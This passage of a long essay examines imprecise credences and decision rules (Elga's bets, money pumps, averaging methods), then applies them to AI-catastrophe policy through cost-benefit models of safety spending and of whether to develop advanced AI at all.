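Anyone who takes both bets gains $5 whatever happens. The person choosing knows about both offers beforehand, learns nothing between them, and cares only about money, valuing every dollar equally. An AI catastrophe might make the winnings worthless, so let the event be a harmless one for which the policymaker's range is also 0.1% to 90%. At a probability of p, the expected values are

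Bet A: 15 − 25p

Bet B: 25p − 10.

A person with an exact credence takes bet A if her credence is below 60% and bet B if it is above 40%. Every credence meets at least one of these conditions, so she never refuses both bets. For the policymaker, bet A is worth −$7.50 at the top of her range and bet B is worth about −$9.98 at the bottom. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore let her refuse A because the event may be likely, then refuse B because it may be unlikely. If she does, she gets nothing, although taking both bets would have guaranteed her $5. The same problem would arise with a narrower range, because Elga can construct a similar pair of bets for any imprecise credence.

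Some defenders of credal sets accept this result. Levi held that a person need not use the same probability function for both choices, and that requiring this would impose "an excessive rigidity" on her judgments over time. Seidenfeld repeated a story that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would bet neither on an event nor against it at odds of 1 to 2, and added that cowards may be rational. Elga admits he has no further argument against people who find it rational to refuse both bets, and can only ask them to picture someone doing it.

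Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong. They argue that someone deciding about bet B can no longer change her answer to bet A, so it doesn't help her to hear that a different sequence of choices would have been better. That excuses her refusal of B, but she knew about both bets before she refused A.

### Ways to avoid refusing both

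The policymaker could apply her decision rule to whole plans instead of single bets. Taking both bets earns $5 more than refusing both, whatever the probability, so maximality and E-admissibility both rule out refusing both. E-admissibility still allows her to take only A, which is best if the probability is below 40%, only B, which is best if it is above 60%, or both, which is best in between.

Elga's objection to planning concerns Sally, who has refused bet A and is now considering bet B. If she is following a plan, she must take B, but she could have refused it if nobody had ever offered her A. Yet her beliefs and the money at stake are the same in both cases, and money is all she cares about. Elga compares a bare duty to keep plans with a bare duty not to break mirrors. The drawback of planning is that a past choice limits Sally even when it no longer affects anything she values. This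 drawback seems small for a government, because legislatures often vote on several measures as a package and other people rely on them to keep their commitments.

Another proposal is that her actions should change her beliefs. Refusing bet A would narrow her range to between 60% and 90%, and she would then accept B. Elga objects that refusing the bet teaches her nothing about the event. On this proposal, someone unsure about the weather would become confident of rain by putting on a poncho, and the policymaker would become confident that the risk is above 12.5% by adopting Strict. The accuracy argument by Builes and colleagues may permit her to narrow her range without evidence, but this proposal requires her to do so.

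The philosopher Sarah Moss allows people to keep their imprecise credences, but holds that a person who acts on one has to "identify with" one exact credence in its range, and may identify with a different one later. Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, interprets this as accepting a claim about probability. Accepting a claim in this sense means reasoning as if it were true, without necessarily believing it, as a builder might budget for the highest figure in a cost estimate.

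In Moss's example, a woman can't tell whether her elderly mother would be happier living with her or with her sister in a distant city. One day she decides that her mother will live with her. She refuses to trade five local bus tickets for 5,000 frequent-flyer miles, because her mother likes the bus. The next morning, without new evidence, she has second thoughts. She now refuses to trade 5,000 miles for six bus tickets, because she expects to need the miles for visits. The two trades together would have gained her a ticket, but Moss sees nothing irrational in refusing both, since people do change their minds about hard questions. They can rarely change their minds in the moment between Elga's two bets, so Moss thinks it is usually irrational to refuse both of those.

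This makes rationality depend on how fast a person can change her mind. A legislature that waited a year between the bets could refuse both without being irrational. The view also doesn't help the policymaker choose between Light and Strict.

Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's argument fails if imprecise credences are vague in the way the word "bald" is. A common treatment of vague words suggests how it could fail. Refusing both bets is wrong however one makes the policymaker's credence exact, so it is wrong without qualification, even if there is no fact about which bet she should have taken. But then there may also be no fact about whether she should adopt Strict.

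Sahlin and Weirich point out in *Unsharp sharpness* that Gamma-maximin avoids the problem without any of these additions. If the policymaker takes bet A, her worst expected value is −$7.50 if she then refuses B and $5 if she accepts it, so she will accept. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B and gain nothing. She can foresee this, so she takes both bets. Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the rule escapes his argument, but notes that it sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid information. The rule had the same drawback in the example of the informant and the coin.

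Elga also considers a rule that treats the midpoint of a range as an exact credence. The policymaker, whose midpoint is 45.05%, would then pay at most $45.05 for a ticket worth $100 if the event happens. Elga thinks that evidence too thin to justify a credence of exactly 45.05% is also too thin to justify a price of exactly $45.05.

### Small improvements

Credal sets also make preferences insensitive to small improvements, which is why cutting the cost of Strict from 50 to 49 left the policymaker undecided between Strict and Light. Every member of her committee would prefer Strict only if its cost fell below 0.5, and Light only if it improved by more than 310.

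In *Should you go with your best guess?*, Anthony DiGiovanni imagines someone who can't say whether a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk, even after giving some weight to the nearly 34,000 people who signed an open letter in favour of one. If the number of signatures rises to 40,000, she has slightly more reason to favour a pause. She updates every probability function in her set, but the functions still disagree, so she still can't say whether a pause would reduce the risk. He concludes that when a judgment depends on several uncertain matters and researchers can make progress on only some of them, their results may leave the judgment as undecided as before.

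Philosophers often use small improvements to argue that a person's preferences can have gaps. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out when such arguments succeed and find that these gaps need not make rational choice impossible.

### Money pumps

A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she either prefers one or regards them as equally good. The policymaker's preferences are incomplete because she neither prefers one of Light and Strict nor regards them as equally good. The usual argument that incomplete preferences are irrational is that they can expose a person to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves her worse off by her own standards.

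Suppose she has adopted Light at its cost of 0.1. Someone offers to replace it with Strict, and she agrees, as E-admissibility permits. He then offers to replace Strict with Light at a cost of 1.1. She may agree to that too, because Light at that cost is still better than Strict at any probability below about 12.2%. She then has Light again, but at an extra cost of 1.

A defender can answer that her preferences allowed those trades without requiring them. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, therefore describes a series of offers meant to force the loss. Applied to the policymaker's options, the series runs as follows.

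1. Adopt Light at a cost of 1.1, or continue.
2. Adopt Light at a cost of 2.1, or continue.
3. Adopt Strict at a cost of 50, or continue.
4. Choose between Light at 0.1 and Strict at 51.

She reasons backwards from the end. At step 4 she might choose either policy. At step 3, continuing could leave her with Strict at 51, which is worse than Strict at 50, and could not lead to anything she prefers to Strict at 50. Under Gustafsson's principle of precaution, she should not continue in such a case, so she would adopt Strict. At step 2 she is in effect choosing between Light at 2.1 and Strict at 50, and might choose either. At step 1, continuing could leave her with Light at 2.1, and could not lead to anything she prefers to Light at 1.1. So she adopts Light at 1.1, even though she could have had it for 0.1 by continuing to the end. Gustafsson adds that a long enough chain of such offers could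 ruin her.

Under the principle of precaution, she treats her own later choice as a danger outside her control, even though she could continue to step 4 and choose Light. *There are no coherence theorems* objects more broadly that theorems about expected utility only prove what follows from certain axioms, and that a money pump argument for accepting one of those axioms needs assumptions that may be false. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies one such assumption, Decision-Tree Separability, which implies that the offers a person has already turned down do not affect what she may rationally choose now.

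Without that assumption, she can adopt a policy of never choosing an option worse than one she has already given up. If she gives up Light at 0.1 for Strict, she will not accept Light at 1.1. In Gustafsson's series, if she turns down Strict at 50, she will not take Strict at 51, so she can safely continue and end up with Light at 0.1. Her preferences still have gaps, but nobody can exploit them in these two cases.

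The reply has the same drawback as planning in Elga's example, because past offers matter even when they don't affect the outcomes still available. Some readers also suspect that a person who follows the policy will gradually come to act as if her preferences were complete. She may, but the ranking she appears to have will depend on the order of the offers, so her behavior gives little reason to think she should have had that ranking from the start. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* (2019) accepts that incomplete preferences expose people to money pumps, but argues that this case against them is weaker than the one against preferences that violate transitivity, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

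### Averaging the range

If these arguments persuade the policymaker to use one number, she still has to choose which one. The usual advice is to average, but there are several ways to average a range of 0.1% to 90%.

| Method | Probability | Better policy | Saving in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the two ends | 3% | Light | 37.9 |
| Geometric mean of their odds | 8.7% | Light | 15.2 |
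| Average with equal weight on each doubling of the probability | 13.2% | Strict | 3.0 |
| Average with equal weight on each doubling of the odds | 25.3% | Strict | 51.2 |
| Average with equal weight on each percentage point | 45.05% | Strict | 130.3 |

The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, here √(0.001 × 0.9) = 0.03. The third method, the log-uniform average, treats the probability as equally likely to lie between 1% and 2% as between 10% and 20%. For a range from a to b it gives (b − a)/ln(b/a), here 0.899/6.80 ≈ 0.13. The values in the table fall on both sides of the threshold between Light and Strict, about 12.5%, so the choice of method decides the policy.

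Some of the methods have flaws that might rule them out. The geometric mean of the probabilities is 3% for a catastrophe and 31.6% for no catastrophe, but the two should add up to 100%. If she rescales them so that they do, the risk is 8.7%, the same result as taking the geometric mean of the odds. The log-uniform average puts the risk at 13.2% when she applies it to the probability of a catastrophe, but when she applies it to the probability of no catastrophe, she gets 39.1%, which implies a risk of 60.9%.

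The geometric mean of the odds has neither flaw, and it also works well with updating on evidence. Suppose an incident multiplies every member's odds of catastrophe by 10. She gets 48.7% whether she averages before or after updating on the incident. With the plain midpoint, she gets 89.1% if she averages first and 49.9% if she averages afterwards. In errata, Elga credits Moss with a related finding, that someone who bets by the midpoints of her ranges may not bet like any rational person with exact probabilities.

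The geometric mean of the odds is therefore attractive for combining the opinions of equally good experts, and Lohn recommends this method, called logarithmic pooling, for experts who share evidence. But the ends of a range aren't necessarily expert opinions. If 0.1% and 90% are the probabilities of catastrophe under two theories, and the policymaker thinks each theory has an even chance of being true, the laws of probability require the plain average, 45.05%. Readers of *Dissolving AI Risk*, which pools estimates by the geometric mean of the odds, disagreed about which mean to use, and one argued for the arithmetic mean, which would have raised the result. A credal set doesn't include weights, so the policymaker can't appeal to equal ones.

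The policymaker might try to justify equal weights by the principle of indifference, under which possibilities are equally likely if there is no reason to favour any of them. DiGiovanni illustrates the difficulty with an example from van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides up to one metre long, and nobody knows anything else about them. The chance that a cube's sides are under half a metre is a half if every length is equally likely, a quarter if every face area is, and an eighth if every volume is. The policymaker has the same problem, because spreading weight equally over percentage points is different from spreading it equally over odds.

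A more elaborate method is to average over many models of the future, giving more weight to simpler ones. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that the result still depends on the language used to describe the models, because a model with a short description in one language may have a long one in another. In the standard version, each extra binary digit in a model's description halves its weight, so a difference of about 13 digits would be enough to move the odds from one end of the policymaker's range to the other. With plenty of data, the choice of language would gradually stop mattering, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to provide it.

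### Indifference applied to survival stories

The principle of indifference gives more moderate answers when it starts from a model of how a catastrophe could happen. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways in which humanity might survive advanced AI. AI might never become extremely powerful, humanity might ban the research, powerful systems might have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the probability is

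0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%.

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) objects that these layers of protection depend on one another. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI has safe goals. He divides oversight into methods that rely on aligned AI and methods that don't, and treats the two as equally likely. If alignment has failed, only the second kind can work, so he lowers the chance of successful oversight from 50% to 25%. This raises the probability of catastrophe from 6.25% to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%. Also separating out oversight that depends on a ban raises it to about 10.4%.

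Grossi's adjustment isn't the only reasonable one. The original model counts oversight as a separate way to survive only where alignment has failed. If oversight without aligned AI has a 25% chance overall, and alignment fails in half of cases, then oversight has a 50% chance within those cases. The total is then 6.25% again. So two people who claim to be indifferent can get different answers from the same division.

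The list of survival stories may also be incomplete. If Grossi adds a category for unknown stories and gives it a 50% chance of saving humanity, the probability falls to 3.125%. If the category turns out to contain four stories, each with a 50% chance, it falls to 0.39%. Light is better than Strict at all of these probabilities, which range from 0.39% to 10.4%. But the decision about the earlier rule that cost 10 depends on which probability is used, because some are above its 5% threshold and others are below it.

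These are also not quite the probabilities the policymaker needs. Her p is the probability of catastrophe if nothing is done, so it should exclude a ban on research. Without the ban, three layers remain and the probability is 12.5%, just above the 12.475% threshold for Strict. Using Grossi's 25% for oversight would raise it to 18.75%.

Grossi concludes that the category for unknown stories makes it unlikely that anyone can give the risk a specific number or range. His argument therefore counts against an estimate of 0.1% to 90% as much as against an estimate of 6.25%. He thinks people can at most give a probability conditional on what they assume about the unknown stories.

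### Whether a best guess is unavoidable

Many people who accept that the numbers are arbitrary still think we can't do without them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also couldn't base their warnings on large statistical trials. It argues that when we have to choose, and doing nothing is just one of the options, there is no alternative to "working with these rough materials". But it describes the probabilities as often imprecise and contested, so the argument supports using rough estimates more than reducing them to one number.

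A stronger argument is that every choice reveals a best guess. If the policymaker adopts Strict, she acts as if the probability were above 12.5%, so she should admit that she believes it is. DiGiovanni replies that beliefs about the total consequences of an action are only one basis for choosing it. If those beliefs leave both Light and Strict open, she can decide on other moral grounds, such as a special duty not to impose grave risks on people who haven't agreed to them. Her choice then reflects her values, and her beliefs about the probability can stay imprecise. It also follows that if she were forced to name a probability, she wouldn't necessarily believe the number she gave.

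Precise Bayesians can say that even a forced answer contains information. Someone with a range of 0.1% to 90% may find 10% more plausible than 89%, and she seems to waste that judgment if she doesn't weight the range accordingly. DiGiovanni answers that she will usually be just as undecided about the weights as she was about the original probability. He adds that her intuitions may be systematically wrong in an unfamiliar field, citing a comparison in Tetlock's work in which undergraduates forecast worse than chance. This shows only that she need not invent a weighting when she lacks good reason for one.

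The record of good forecasters is probably the best evidence for exact numbers. Superforecasters give precise probabilities on difficult geopolitical questions and do much better than chance. DiGiovanni accepts that record, but replies that declining to give an exact forecast isn't the same as picking one at random. He also doubts that skill in geopolitics carries over to the distant effects of advanced AI, which nobody has a record of forecasting. The tournament organisers could not link near-term accuracy to long-term forecasts, which supports his doubt. The evidence might justify probabilities to the nearest percentage point on ordinary questions without justifying the finer distinctions that rare events require.

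Another complaint is that imprecise beliefs permit almost anything once a person cares about every effect of her actions, however remote. DiGiovanni discusses the choice between a charity that distributes malaria bednets and one that grants wishes to sick children. Bednets save lives, but they may also affect population growth, natural resources and technology for centuries, and plausible probability functions disagree about whether the total effect is better. Maximality then permits donating to either charity. A July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum recommends Elga's paper as a reason not to worry about such conclusions, since they rely on imprecise probabilities.

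DiGiovanni blames the scale of the goal, not the decision rule. Maximality gives sensible advice for ordinary goals, because no plausible probability function makes it safer to wander blindly into a road than to use the pavement. The policy example falls between ordinary goals and large-scale ones. It involves a single event with a fixed loss, and maximality ruled out None and Clumsy but left open a choice that matters a great deal.

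DiGiovanni concedes that the ends of a range are arbitrary too, but thinks two arbitrary bounds misrepresent a person's beliefs less than one arbitrary number. The example partly supports him. If the policymaker lowers the bottom of her range from 0.1% to 0.01%, the log-uniform average falls from 13.2% to 9.9%, which changes the recommended policy from Strict to Light. Under E-admissibility, Light and Strict both remain permissible, so that comparison doesn't depend on exactly where the range begins. But the same change also makes doing nothing permissible.

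## Cost-benefit models run across the interval

The policy example uses invented costs and effects, so it shows how a threshold works but not where a real one lies. Economists have built models with more realistic numbers, including two by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. One is about how much to spend on making AI safer, assuming that companies will build advanced AI anyway. The other is about whether to build it at all.

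### Jones's model of safety spending

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a typical person who divides her income between consumption and safety spending for T years. At the end of that time, AI either causes human extinction or it doesn't. She chooses the amount of spending, x, that maximises

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV,

where u(c) is her well-being from what she consumes in the meantime, δ(x) is the risk of extinction, V is the value of the rest of her life, and β discounts that value because it comes later. The risk falls with spending according to

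δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, which corresponds to the policymaker's p. Spending can remove at most a share φ of this risk, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In this function, spending may not reduce the risk, but it never increases it. Jones sets α using ξ, the share of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a year's gross domestic product (GDP) on safety, which gives α = −T ln(1 − ξ).

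In his baseline, he sets the risk at 1%, the period at ten years, and both φ and ξ at 0.5. Spending a year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

Jones starts from the value American government agencies ordinarily place on a statistical life, about $10 million, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. That is about 180 times average yearly consumption. He lowers the multiple to about 120 because he discounts the future by 1% a year and because an average 40-year-old will have fewer years left when the danger arrives. His baseline puts no value on future generations.

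The best budget is the one at which another dollar of safety is worth exactly what it costs. If s is the share of GDP spent on safety, this happens when

e^(αs) = αφδ₀ × 122 × (1 − s)².

The number 122 is the value of life before rounding, and the last term reflects that each additional dollar a person gives up hurts more. The solution is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years at the baseline, 8.3% with a risk of 0.5%, and 23.2% with a risk of 2%. If the person also values one future generation as large as the present one, the baseline budget rises to 29.5%. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

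Jones also solved the model 10 million times with random parameters, including a risk drawn uniformly from 0% to 2%. The budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the runs and zero in about 33%, mostly runs that combined a low risk with ineffective spending. Raising the top of the risk range to 10% increased the average budget to 20.7% of GDP.

The average of many best budgets isn't the best budget for someone who is uncertain, though. Expected well-being in the model is linear in the risk, so a person whose only uncertainty was about the risk, spread evenly from 0% to 2%, should spend 15.8%, the same as if she knew the risk was 1%. The policymaker can't use either figure, because her credal set gives her no weights to average with, and most of her range lies far above 2%.

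### The budget at each end of the range

Jones gives an approximation that makes the effect of the risk easy to see. With his baseline values, it is

s ≈ 60δ₀ − 0.2,

which reaches zero at a risk of about 0.33%. The approximation is crude, since it gives a budget of 40% at a risk of 1%, where the full equation gives 15.8%. The full equation justifies some spending whenever αφδ₀ × 122 is greater than 1, which puts the threshold at about 0.24%. Both versions give a budget of zero at the bottom of the policymaker's range, and Jones himself uses a risk of 0.1% as an example of when to spend nothing. He doesn't calculate a budget for a risk of 90%, but putting that figure into his equation gives about 60% of GDP.

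The published budgets appear too large, however, because the equation measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of safety spending as only one year's. By Jones's own estimate, people would pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death, so lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75% is worth about $25,000 each. In the baseline, that reduction costs a full year's GDP, or about $85,000 each. The recommended budget would cost about $134,000 each over ten years and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 each.

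Counting the cost of all ten years divides the right-hand side of the equation by ten, so a budget that the published equation justifies at a risk of 1% would require a risk of 10%. Jones did not publish the corrected figures in this table or the figures for risks above 2%, which come from solving his equation with his baseline values.

| Risk without spending | Best yearly budget, published equation | Best yearly budget, counting all ten years |
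|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |
| 90% | 59.6% | 38.5% |

The correction moves the threshold from 0.24% to about 2.4%, which is still inside the policymaker's range. She can rule out any yearly budget above 38.5% of GDP, because 38.5% has a higher expected value at every probability in that range. Every smaller budget, including zero, is best at some probability in the range, so maximality and E-admissibility both permit it. Gamma-maximin picks 38.5%. Minimax regret picks about 25%, which is smaller but still enormous for a risk that might be 0.1%.

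More effective spending lowers the threshold. If a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the published threshold falls to 0.10%, almost exactly the bottom of her range, and the corrected one falls to 1%. If it would eliminate only 20%, the thresholds rise to 0.73% and 7.3%. Jones considers values up to 99%, but even at 99% the corrected threshold is 0.36%, which is still above the bottom of her range. So with the correction, no value he considers would settle that she should spend something. More effective spending can also mean a smaller budget. At a risk of 1%, the published budget is smaller at 80% than at 50%, because less money is enough.

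In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that nobody has to believe in a 90% risk before acting, and that even 1% would justify economically large measures. With the corrected cost and baseline effectiveness, 1% isn't enough. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls it straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, or a third of 1% of GDP. At baseline effectiveness, spending that much every year is better than spending nothing only if the risk is above about 2.4%. Anyone who accepts the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers could endorse that budget, but the policymaker's credal set includes probabilities both above and below 2.4%.

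### Small budgets and the first dollars

Everything so far assumes that the first dollars reduce the risk only slightly. Shulman and Thornley are much more optimistic in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They propose measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They expect these measures to lower the chance of a global catastrophe (one that kills at least five billion people) by at least 0.1 percentage points. The reduction per dollar is about 30 times that in Jones's baseline.

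They estimate the benefit in steps, choosing cautious values throughout:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so removing 0.1 points of risk lowers each American's risk of death by 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
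- Discounting that sum by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

The benefit is well above the $400 billion cost, and would still be about $517 billion counting only Americans alive today. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is a better estimate. With that figure, the Department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

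Shulman and Thornley write that their risk estimates need not be accurate, because it is often enough that the risks "exceed some low value". That seems right for the whole set of measures, which doesn't depend on AI alone. They argue that the pandemic measures would be worth having even if they only helped against pandemics about as damaging as Covid-19. But they allow at most $10 billion of the $400 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade.

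If removing 0.1 percentage points of risk is worth $646 billion, a $10 billion AI programme has to remove only about 0.0015 points to justify its cost. That is about 1.5% of the risk at the bottom of the policymaker's range and less than 0.002% of the risk at the top. If she is confident that the programme would remove at least 1.5% of whatever risk there is within the decade, it is worth funding on every probability in her credal set. A yearly budget of $100 billion, or $1 trillion over the decade, would have to remove about 0.155 points, which is more than the entire risk at the bottom of her range. On these cautious values, her range can therefore settle whether to fund a small programme but not a large one.

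### Percentage points and shares of the risk

The mathematician Timothy Gowers makes a similar argument without putting a price on lives. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he explains why he agreed to advise the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which his fellow Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. He doesn't know how worried to be about extinction, but he says that if mathematicians can reduce its probability by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

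His total requires a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, since a thousandth of the world's population is a little over eight million people. This saves the same number of lives in expectation whether the risk falls from 90% to 89.9% or from 0.1% to zero. But cutting a 90% risk by one part in 900 might be easy, whereas eliminating a 0.1% risk is probably impossible. If the mathematicians instead removed a thousandth of the risk, whatever its size, they would save about 8,000 lives in expectation at the bottom of the policymaker's range and over seven million at the top.

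The same distinction applies to the policy example, where each rule removes a share of the risk and its value therefore depends on p. If a rule with cost c instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, d, it is worth having when

dL > c,

and p no longer appears. Light costs 0.1 and a catastrophe costs 1,000, so Light has to remove 0.01 points. Strict costs 50 and has to remove five points to beat doing nothing.

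A policymaker who states benefits in percentage points still has to consider how large the risk is. No policy can remove five points from a risk of 1%, so anyone who says that Strict removes five points is also saying that the risk is at least 5%. A fixed reduction makes the most sense for a policy that closes one route to catastrophe whose probability is known fairly well. For general safety research, it seems more natural to state the benefit as a share of the risk, because the research does little if the systems would have been safe anyway.

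Some choices depend on neither the level of the risk nor the size of the reduction. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that must take computing power for additional safety research from either its customers or its research on more capable models. Taking it from customers sacrifices less if they would get more than about 63.5% of the company's computing power once development is complete. This threshold is the same whether the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, which the extra safety research lowers to 51%, or 25%, which it lowers to 14%, even though the benefit differs a great deal between the two cases. Once a government has decided to require more safety research, people who disagree about the risk could therefore agree on where the computing power should come from, provided they also agree on the model's other assumptions.

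### Whether to develop advanced AI at all

Jones's earlier model asks whether to take the risk in the first place. In the version that Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses to calculate cutoffs, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, but first brings a one-time chance that everyone dies. A society should use the technology if that chance is below

1 − (total well-being without AI ÷ total well-being with successful AI).

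The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In one of Jones's cases, a person's well-being in a year is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It is 6 today, and even unlimited wealth could not raise it above 7. Future years count for less because of a 1% discount rate and a 1% yearly chance of death. Over all future years, total well-being is then

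without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325

with AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7.

The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Consumption grows much faster with AI, but the people who enjoy it are already rich enough to gain little from it.

Longer lives are worth more to them. If AI also halves the yearly chance of death, total well-being rises to about 458 and the cutoff rises to 29%. Jones's other cases use the parameter γ, which is higher when extra consumption loses its value faster. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being.

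| γ | Cutoff if AI only raises growth | Cutoff if AI also halves mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to logarithmic) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Jones's slides summarise the results as 33% for logarithmic utility, 2% or less for more risk-averse people, and 25% for the same risk-averse people if AI halves mortality. The 33% comes from a simpler model, in which society chooses how long to run a dangerous AI. If the AI has a 1% chance of ending the world each year, society should run it for 40 years, by which time consumption is 55 times higher and the total risk has reached 33%. If the yearly chance is 2%, society should never switch it on. The 33% is therefore the total risk people would take in one case, and they would not accept every gamble with a 33% risk.

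All the cutoffs in the table fall inside the policymaker's range, so maximality and E-admissibility permit both developing AI and refusing to. Gamma-maximin rejects development because the top of her range, 90%, is above every cutoff. With only two options, minimax regret rejects development when the midpoint of her range, 45.05%, is above the cutoff. This is true in every case except the one with nearly logarithmic utility and halved mortality.

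The philosopher Nick Bostrom gets a cutoff outside her range. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, begins with a simple choice between launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, now and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it and would have about 1,400 if it succeeded, because medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching raises life expectancy if

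(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. Every probability from 0.1% to 90% then supports launching.

This settled answer depends on the assumed length of life. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the cutoff would be 33%, and it rises above 90% only when life expectancy exceeds 400 years. The calculation also counts only the life expectancy of people alive now. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. The best delay is longest when the initial risk is high and safety improves fairly slowly, so the size of the risk matters again even with very long lives at stake.

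Adding other options also weakens Jones's case for taking large risks. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by allowing for 2% growth in the years without AI, where Jones's simpler model has none. In one case this shortens the best period for running a dangerous AI from 37 years to 15. A six-month pause for safety work raises total well-being in some of Houlden's cases and lowers it in others, depending on how much safer AI becomes and how heavily people discount the future.

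Safety spending is easier to justify across a wide range of probabilities because it can be any size. The policymaker can look for a programme small and effective enough to be worthwhile at 0.1%, and such a programme will also be worthwhile at 90%. Development in Jones's model is all or nothing, so she can't scale it down until it is acceptable at both ends of her range. Safety work can still make development acceptable by lowering the risk. If Jones's cutoff is 4.9% and the risk is 6%, safety work that removes a quarter of the risk brings it down to 4.5%, which is below the cutoff.

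### When the inputs are as uncertain as the risk

A critic could say that these models only replace one unknown number with several. Nobody knows how much risk a billion dollars would remove, how many years remain to spend it, or whether AI would halve mortality. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) adds that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without considering what incentives it would have to harm or help them.

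The inputs are not equally uncertain, however. Jones varies the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, a factor of three, whereas the top of the policymaker's range is 900 times the bottom. Disagreement about the value of life can therefore change an answer only if the risk is fairly close to the threshold. The objection is much stronger for the effectiveness of spending, which could be almost zero. Jones's simulations include that possibility, which is one of the main reasons a third of them give a budget of zero.

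For a yes-or-no decision about a single programme, the policymaker doesn't need a separate estimate of every input. Light breaks even if it removes 0.01 percentage points of risk, whatever combination of risk and effectiveness produces that reduction. She can check the worst combination she considers possible. If Light might remove only 5% of a 0.1% risk, the reduction would be 0.005 points, which is too small. Government agencies use a similar break-even calculation when they can't estimate a rule's benefits. The worst combination may be too pessimistic if the inputs are related. For example, every probability function in her credal set that assigns a low risk might also assign Light a high effectiveness, in which case none of them contains the worst combination.

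Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the same idea to the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured in terms of risk removed. He considers a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI development by no more than 12 months. In his scenario, which has a 75% chance of catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed, no policy can keep both promises unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as he assumes. A company that does its safety research first and then develops AI at the normal pace can meet both limits if the research is slightly more productive than that minimum. If the research is just productive enough for this plan to work, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

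The regulator needs evidence only that productivity is above a certain level, which is less demanding than an exact estimate. That evidence doesn't exist yet either, and Gan takes his scenario from other people's judgments. But the models help show which evidence is worth collecting. Evidence that a $10 billion safety programme removes at least 1.5% of the risk would settle the decision at every probability in the policymaker's range. In every case Jones tabulates for 10% growth, the cutoff for developing AI would stay inside her range even if she knew the economic benefits perfectly.

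## Policies that might raise the risk they aim to lower

In Jones's model, safety spending can fail to reduce the risk but can never increase it. The policies in the running example can't increase it either, since each removes a fixed share of the risk. Real policies might increase it. For example, research on controlling AI might help companies build more powerful systems, and a ban on new models might weaken the research meant to make them safe.

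### An effect that could go either way

Suppose the policymaker is no longer sure what Light does. She thinks it could change the risk by anything from a 20% cut to a 5% rise, and her credal set has a member for every combination of such an effect with a probability of catastrophe between 0.1% and 90%. If r is the share of the risk that Light removes, r now runs from −5% to 20%. Light costs 0.1 and a catastrophe costs 1,000, so Light does better than None when 1,000rp > 0.1, or

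rp > 0.0001.

Every p above 0.05% meets this condition when r is fixed at 20%, but no p meets it when r is below zero, because a probability can't be negative. Maximality removes an option only if a single rival beats it under every member of the set, so it no longer removes None once the set includes a negative r.

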